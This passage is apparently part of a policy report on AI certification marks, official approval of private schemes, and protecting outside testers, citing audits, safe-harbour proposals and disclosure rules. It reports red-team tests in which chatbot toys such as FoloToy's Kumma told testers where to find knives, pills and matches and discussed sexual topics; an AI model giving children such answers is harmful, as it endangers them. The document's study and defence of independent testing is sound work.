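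5. Compare the certificate's scope, software version and dates with what you are buying, and read the small print for words such as "voluntary".
6. For a private badge, ask for the criteria and the test results, and find out who ran the tests and who paid.

The masks would have failed the second step, and the chatbot team's certificate would have failed the fifth. The claim "Aligned with the EU AI Act" rarely passes the first step, because there is usually no issuer to ask.

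### What AI frameworks claim for themselves

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria for AI, made clear in its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems* (2023) that its criteria did not yet have official force. It leaves approval of its scheme for British data protection law to the regulator's "sole discretion" and treats that approval as a step still to come. It expects certifiers to hold a ForHumanity licence and, where this applies, national accreditation. A company that misrepresents its certification mark can receive a warning and may then lose its certificate.

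The vocabulary could still mislead someone who sees only a phrase of it. ForHumanity trains and examines people as "ForHumanity Certified Auditors" and sometimes describes them as "accredited". One of its courses covers the EU AI Act. The manual also lists certifying bodies, notified bodies and auditors under a single heading. Someone who passed the exam could truthfully write "certified auditor, EU AI Act" on a business card, and a client could think this meant they had legal authority. "Passed ForHumanity's exam on its EU AI Act criteria" would be longer but much harder to misread.

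The manual also provides for both criteria that a regulator has approved, which only the regulator can change, and criteria that ForHumanity maintains by itself. A buyer who receives a ForHumanity certificate should ask which kind the certifier used. Certificates normally last 12 months, so the answer may change from year to year.

IEEE, the international engineers' association, describes CertifAIEd as a programme for assessing the ethics of autonomous intelligent systems. The criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE does not claim legal standing for the programme in that description, and a CertifAIEd mark, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Confusion is more likely to come from IEEE's reputation. Because IEEE also writes technical standards, including the ones behind Wi-Fi, a buyer may assume that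 its mark is evidence of compliance with the Act.

Either organisation's clients can mislead people even if the organisation itself has done nothing wrong. The mask sellers made ECM's wording sound more official at each step, and a vendor's sales team can do the same with an ethics mark. A framework's owner can make this harder by licensing the mark only with a fixed sentence that states who assessed what, when, and with what legal effect.

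### An example of honest wording

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt software that reads emotions from faces for an interactive art installation, then assessed it against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. They covered two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness, and concluded that the improved system met the criteria for both.

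They also explain that they judged their own system, which isn't the same as an independent assessment. They write that the catalogue isn't a harmonised standard and that using it "does not constitute this legally required conformity process". They repeat in the abstract that such catalogues can't substitute for the missing standards, which is good practice because many people will read only the abstract.

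Autischer and colleagues are less careful about fairness. Their abstract claims "comprehensive fairness across demographic groups", but the software recognised the right emotion in only 46% of faces of people aged 70 or over, compared with more than 68% of younger faces. They disclose this later in the paper, explaining that they couldn't find more training data and that older people weren't the installation's main audience. Still, a company could mislead its customers by quoting the abstract in an advertisement.

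A fair label for the system would read: "The developers assessed this system against Fraunhofer's catalogue, for reliability and fairness only. It was correct for 68% of faces overall and 46% of those aged 70 or over. This was not a conformity assessment under the AI Act." Few marketing departments would choose this wording, which is a good reason for the framework's owner to write it.

### How a private scheme can gain official standing

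A private framework doesn't have to stay unofficial. Articles 42 and 43 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, let private organisations apply for official approval of their certification criteria. Suppose FairRank's owner wants to certify how vendors handle applicants' personal data:

1. The owner submits its criteria to a national data protection authority. For a seal that is valid across the EU, the European Data Protection Board, which brings those authorities together, must approve them.
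2. A certifier that wants to use the criteria gets accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both. If the national accreditation body does it, the certifier must meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, and the authority's extra requirements. Accreditation lasts for up to five years.
3. The certifier assesses the vendor's data processing and can issue a certificate for up to three years. The authority can order it to withdraw the certificate.
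4. The Board lists approved schemes in a public register.

The procedure works in practice. In 2022 the Board approved the criteria of Europrivacy, a private scheme, as the first EU-wide seal.

Approval has a limited legal effect. A certified vendor can use the certificate as evidence of compliance, and an authority must take it into account when deciding on a fine, but the vendor remains fully responsible for obeying the law. The certificate would cover only data protection. FairRank's owner could advertise "GDPR certification criteria approved by the data protection authority", but not "officially approved AI", because nobody would have assessed whether the software ranks nurses accurately.

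The AI Act has no comparable procedure for private certification schemes. A scheme's owner could offer its criteria to CEN and CENELEC for use in a harmonised standard. The criteria would then have legal weight, but the owner would no longer control them. A GDPR-style procedure would be better for frameworks whose owners often improve their tests, as long as the authority could approve small changes quickly.

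Tennessee's privacy law takes a different approach. According to Sridhar, a company that the state accuses of breaking the law can cite its voluntary privacy programme in its defence if the programme follows a NIST framework and meets other criteria. Officials don't have to approve criteria in advance, but buyers may not learn whether a programme is good enough until a case goes to court.

Official approval can also make a weak scheme seem more trustworthy than it is. *Certified storytelling*, a briefing from the campaign group Fern, examines three large private schemes that certify the removal of carbon from the atmosphere and are expected to seek recognition from the European Commission. Fern argues that the EU's rules can't guarantee trustworthy credits or repair the faults it found in the schemes. Fern campaigns against relying on such credits, but its objection would apply equally to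 AI. If an authority approved FairRank's criteria and the tests then missed obvious bias, buyers would be worse off than with an unofficial badge, because they would have stopped asking for the results. An authority that approves a scheme should therefore publish its reasons, review the scheme's failures and announce any withdrawal of approval in the register where buyers first found the scheme.

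## How can scrutiny stay open to people without accreditation?

Journalists, parents and university researchers can test an AI system without certifying it. People like these have found serious faults that official checks missed, so rules about who may certify AI should leave them free to test it and publish what they find.

### Faults that outsiders found

NIST, the US standards institute, regularly tests face recognition software. For years it didn't measure whether the software worked equally well for different groups of people, according to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022).

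In 2018 two outside researchers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, published "Gender Shades", a test of three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 portraits of members of parliament in Africa and Europe and sorted them by gender and skin tone. The worst program misclassified about 35% of the darker-skinned women, while all three misclassified fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. When NIST examined demographic differences in 2019, it found that face recognition software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Buolamwini and Gebru hadn't found that fault, because they studied a different task, but they had compared groups that the official tests lumped together.

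American toy inspection had a similar gap. In the first half of 2025, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued 498 violation notices for toys, including 65 for too much lead, but it had no rules on what a toy could say to a child. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots and asked them about dangerous objects, drugs, sex and violence. They also examined the toys' privacy, parental controls and tactics for keeping a child playing. One toy couldn't stay online long enough for a full test.

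Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. It also discussed sexual topics at length and introduced new ones itself. The other three toys usually avoided questions about sex, drugs and violence early in a conversation. OpenAI, whose model Kumma used by default, suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025).

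PIRG found much the same problems in 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, adds that NBC News easily got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail, and that there are still no rules on such conversations. But a new California law will soon ban sales of these toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

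After PIRG's report and a letter from more than 150 organisations and experts, Amazon removed many of the AI toys. It says brands must get its approval before selling AI toys. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes a campaigner who finds it unclear how that approval will work and wants the process made public. Until Amazon publishes its criteria, parents will still need outsiders to test the toys it approves.

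### How a certification regime can shut outsiders out

The four toys PIRG tested cost $494 in total, while UKAS accreditation costs a small certifier about £56,000 over the first cycle. If the law had allowed only accredited bodies to test toys, PIRG would probably never have tested Kumma.

Access is another barrier. Licensed auditors would see unredacted documents under the American bills, and developers already give a few chosen assessors internal access. Everyone else has to test most commercial models through an account that the developer controls. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading developers' terms of service banned much of this testing, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The terms also let developers close accounts without giving a reason or hearing an appeal. Midjourney repeatedly suspended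 an artist who had found that its image generator copied existing works. Such suspensions can quickly cost a tester hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

Longpre and colleagues rely partly on their own experiences and informal conversations with other researchers. They admit that this sample leaves out anyone too worried to start their research, so it can't measure how much work the terms prevented.

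Some companies have gone further than closing accounts. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a demand to stop, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, subpoenaed civil society groups. A small organisation may give up after one legal threat because it can't afford a court case, even if it might win.

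Certification can also make officials less willing to listen. If Hollin, the laboratory of eight biologists, reported a fault in a product built to a harmonised standard, it would have to overcome the presumption of conformity. A busy official might prefer a familiar certifier's paperwork to a report from an unaccredited laboratory.

### What auditors said in 2022

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or related work, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Of the survey respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit.

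Almost all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, and 82% wanted it to require at least some disclosure of the results. Asked to rank 13 priorities for regulation, 75 respondents put accrediting auditors last, though some may have supported it and considered the other 12 more urgent.

The survey also found that half of the third-party auditors lacked the data or technical access they needed, while none of the companies' internal auditors did. Only 11 respondents were third-party auditors, so the exact share is unreliable, but the difference is unsurprising. Most respondents were in the United States, and almost none were in Africa, Asia or South America.

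Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommended considering accreditation because many auditors worried about careless work by their peers. They warned that accreditation should not "lock out" independent researchers, journalists and community groups, who may be the most motivated to expose harm.

Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in other fields, including nursing homes, organic food and children's products. All 13 gave auditors access to some confidential information. Wherever a company chose and paid its own third-party auditor, the auditor needed accreditation. The researchers concluded that AI auditors should be accredited too, and that accreditation should be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics.

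Opening accreditation to journalists would help those who want to see confidential data. But if journalists needed accreditation to test anything, an accreditation body could stop a newspaper's testing by withdrawing its status. Established firms might also shape the entry rules. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. A community group with a $494 budget would carry little weight in such a field.

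### Restrict the certificate, not the test

The law can avoid this problem by controlling official titles and the legal effect of certificates while leaving testing and publication open.

| Activity | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Testing a publicly available system and publishing the results | Anyone |
| Examining a company's confidential data | People whom an independent body has vetted |
| Issuing a certificate that a law requires | Bodies with the necessary official status |
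| Using a title such as "notified body" | Only those who hold it |

This division makes sense because finding a fault takes much less evidence than certifying that there are none. One recorded conversation is enough to prove that a toy can tell a child where the knives are, while a certifier who calls the toy safe is making a claim about every conversation it might have. If a toy gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 50, a tester has a 67% chance of missing the fault in 20 conversations and a 13% chance of missing it in 100. PIRG could therefore expose Kumma with a small test, but finding no faults in a small test would not have justified a safety certificate.

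EU law mostly follows this pattern. A university can't issue a notified body's certificate for face recognition software, but the AI Act doesn't stop it from testing the software and publishing the error rates. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) goes further and treats audits by researchers and civil society as a vital part of the EU's system.

California's AB 1405 comes closer to restricting testing itself, because it will bar unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits even if they don't sell them. These seem to be audits of internal controls, so a newspaper could probably still question a chatbot from outside without registering. Legislators could remove the doubt with one sentence: "Anyone may test an AI system they can lawfully use and publish the results, provided they do not present them as an official certificate."

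### When an outsider gets it wrong

A bad test can ruin an honest company or reassure people who should be worried. Accreditation offers less protection against this than it seems to, because experts haven't agreed on how to test AI either. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about evaluators' science and independence, even though Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with them.

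Publishing the method and data lets critics look for mistakes. In 2016, ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, a program that scored defendants' risk of committing another crime. They compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

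Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica had released its data and code, so outsiders could check both claims. Researchers later proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair by both measures at once. An accreditation body might have rejected ProPublica's measure in advance, in which case courts would have known less about the scores they were using.

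Companies can also misuse an outsider's work. Clearview AI claimed that its software was "100% accurate" for all demographic groups when tested with a method from the American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group that had criticised face recognition. Rules against false claims of approval should cover companies that use an outsider's name in this way.

### When a test reveals something dangerous

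Hollin might find a question that gets a model to explain how to make a virus more contagious. Publishing the question would help an attacker before the developer could respond.

Longpre and colleagues propose borrowing the rules that security researchers follow for software flaws. Testers report a flaw promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Testers who find other people's private data must stop, report it and delete all copies. Anyone who breaks these rules loses legal protection, so the proposal gives criminals no new permission. Longpre and colleagues also argue that strict terms of service mainly discourage honest testers, since malicious users look for the same flaws anyway.

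The answer is convincing for a flaw the developer can fix, but weaker for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded and the dangerous question may work as well on day 91 as on day one. In that case, Hollin should publish that the flaw exists, how serious it is and how often the model gave a harmful answer, but never the question. A government laboratory could hold the details and confirm the result. The developer shouldn't decide alone what is too dangerous to publish, because it could claim danger to hide a finding that is merely embarrassing.

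### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two kinds of safe harbour.

Under a legal safe harbour, a developer promises not to sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the research and agrees to treat the testing as authorised under American anti-hacking law. The most important condition is that the developer can't be the only judge of good faith.

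Under a technical safe harbour, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, offers an open appeal and restores accounts it has wrongly closed. It is difficult to tell a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one, so Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet testers and take responsibility for any misuse. This would help a doctoral student more than a parent with no institution to vet them, who would have to rely on the appeal.

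A company's promise also can't prevent a criminal prosecution. Asking a model to generate some kinds of images is illegal in certain countries, even as a test, so only a government can protect that research. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop. But Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where a speaker said the law should also explicitly protect people who test for bias or harmful answers, which are not security flaws.

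Developers can allow outside testing without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company can already publish permission to test its systems and promise not to retaliate against researchers who report flaws.

### Where to report a flaw

Safe harbours work best if testers know whom to tell. At the Stanford workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said he reports AI flaws by writing a paper and putting it online. Software security has settled rules for reporting flaws, but a flaw in an AI model can affect every company that builds on it.

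FoloToy's bear Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match when testers switched it to a model from Mistral, a French company. FoloToy could have added a filter to the bear, but only Mistral could have retrained the model, and other toymakers using it also needed to know about the problem. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented coordinated flaw disclosure, which includes a process for settling disputes over whether something counts as a flaw, because an AI company may reply that its model is working as intended.

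Many companies aren't ready to receive vulnerability reports from outsiders. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. Only 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and 18% explicitly mentioned AI-specific vulnerabilities.

### Which developers protect testers

No major developer offered comprehensive protection for third-party researchers in February 2025, though some offered partial protection, according to Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, but the exact scope was unclear. In March 2024, Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Midjourney had no safe harbour.

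In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that helps others receive reports of security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. It protects testers only at companies that adopt it. Policies can change at any time, so Hollin should save a copy of the developer's current one before it starts, and check that it:

- covers harmful answers and bias as well as security
- protects accounts as well as promising not to sue
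- lets someone outside the company settle disputes over good faith
- allows publication after a fixed period

### Rights to data and complaints

Outside researchers can't detect some faults without data that only the company holds. For example, they can't tell how often a social network recommends self-harm videos to teenagers. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to such data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

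A researcher applies to a national authority, which checks the application and tells the platform to provide the data. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must study risks to society as a whole and publish their results free of charge. The detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025.

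Raji and colleagues criticised the draft law for giving access only to academics. The final version partly addresses this by also letting researchers at non-profit groups use data that is already public on a platform. Most journalists still can't get the confidential data. The right of access also doesn't cover the hospital's CV-ranking software or the X-ray program, and the AI Act has no equivalent for them.

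Under Article 85 of the AI Act, though, any person or organisation can report a suspected breach to a market surveillance authority without being accredited. The authority must take the complaint into account. Hollin could attach its test results, and the authority could then demand documents that the laboratory has no right to see.

Complaints can be good evidence. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections. But they also cite research showing that people in poorer areas were less likely to report problems with their streets. People also can't complain about software if they don't know it was used to assess them, which is likely one reason New York has had few complaints about hiring tools. Authorities should therefore run some tests themselves where nobody has complained.

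### Publishing what an audit covered

Outsiders can use their time better if they know what the official auditor has already tested, but few auditors tell them. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, and only seven provided any documentation. Several said their clients' confidentiality agreements prevented it.

Bogen recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. Raji and colleagues want a register of audit reports, with summaries that are public or available to vetted people on request. A summary can leave out trade secrets and dangerous details and still be useful. If the register recorded that a certifier had tested the X-ray program only on adults, a children's hospital would know to run its own test before relying on the certificate.
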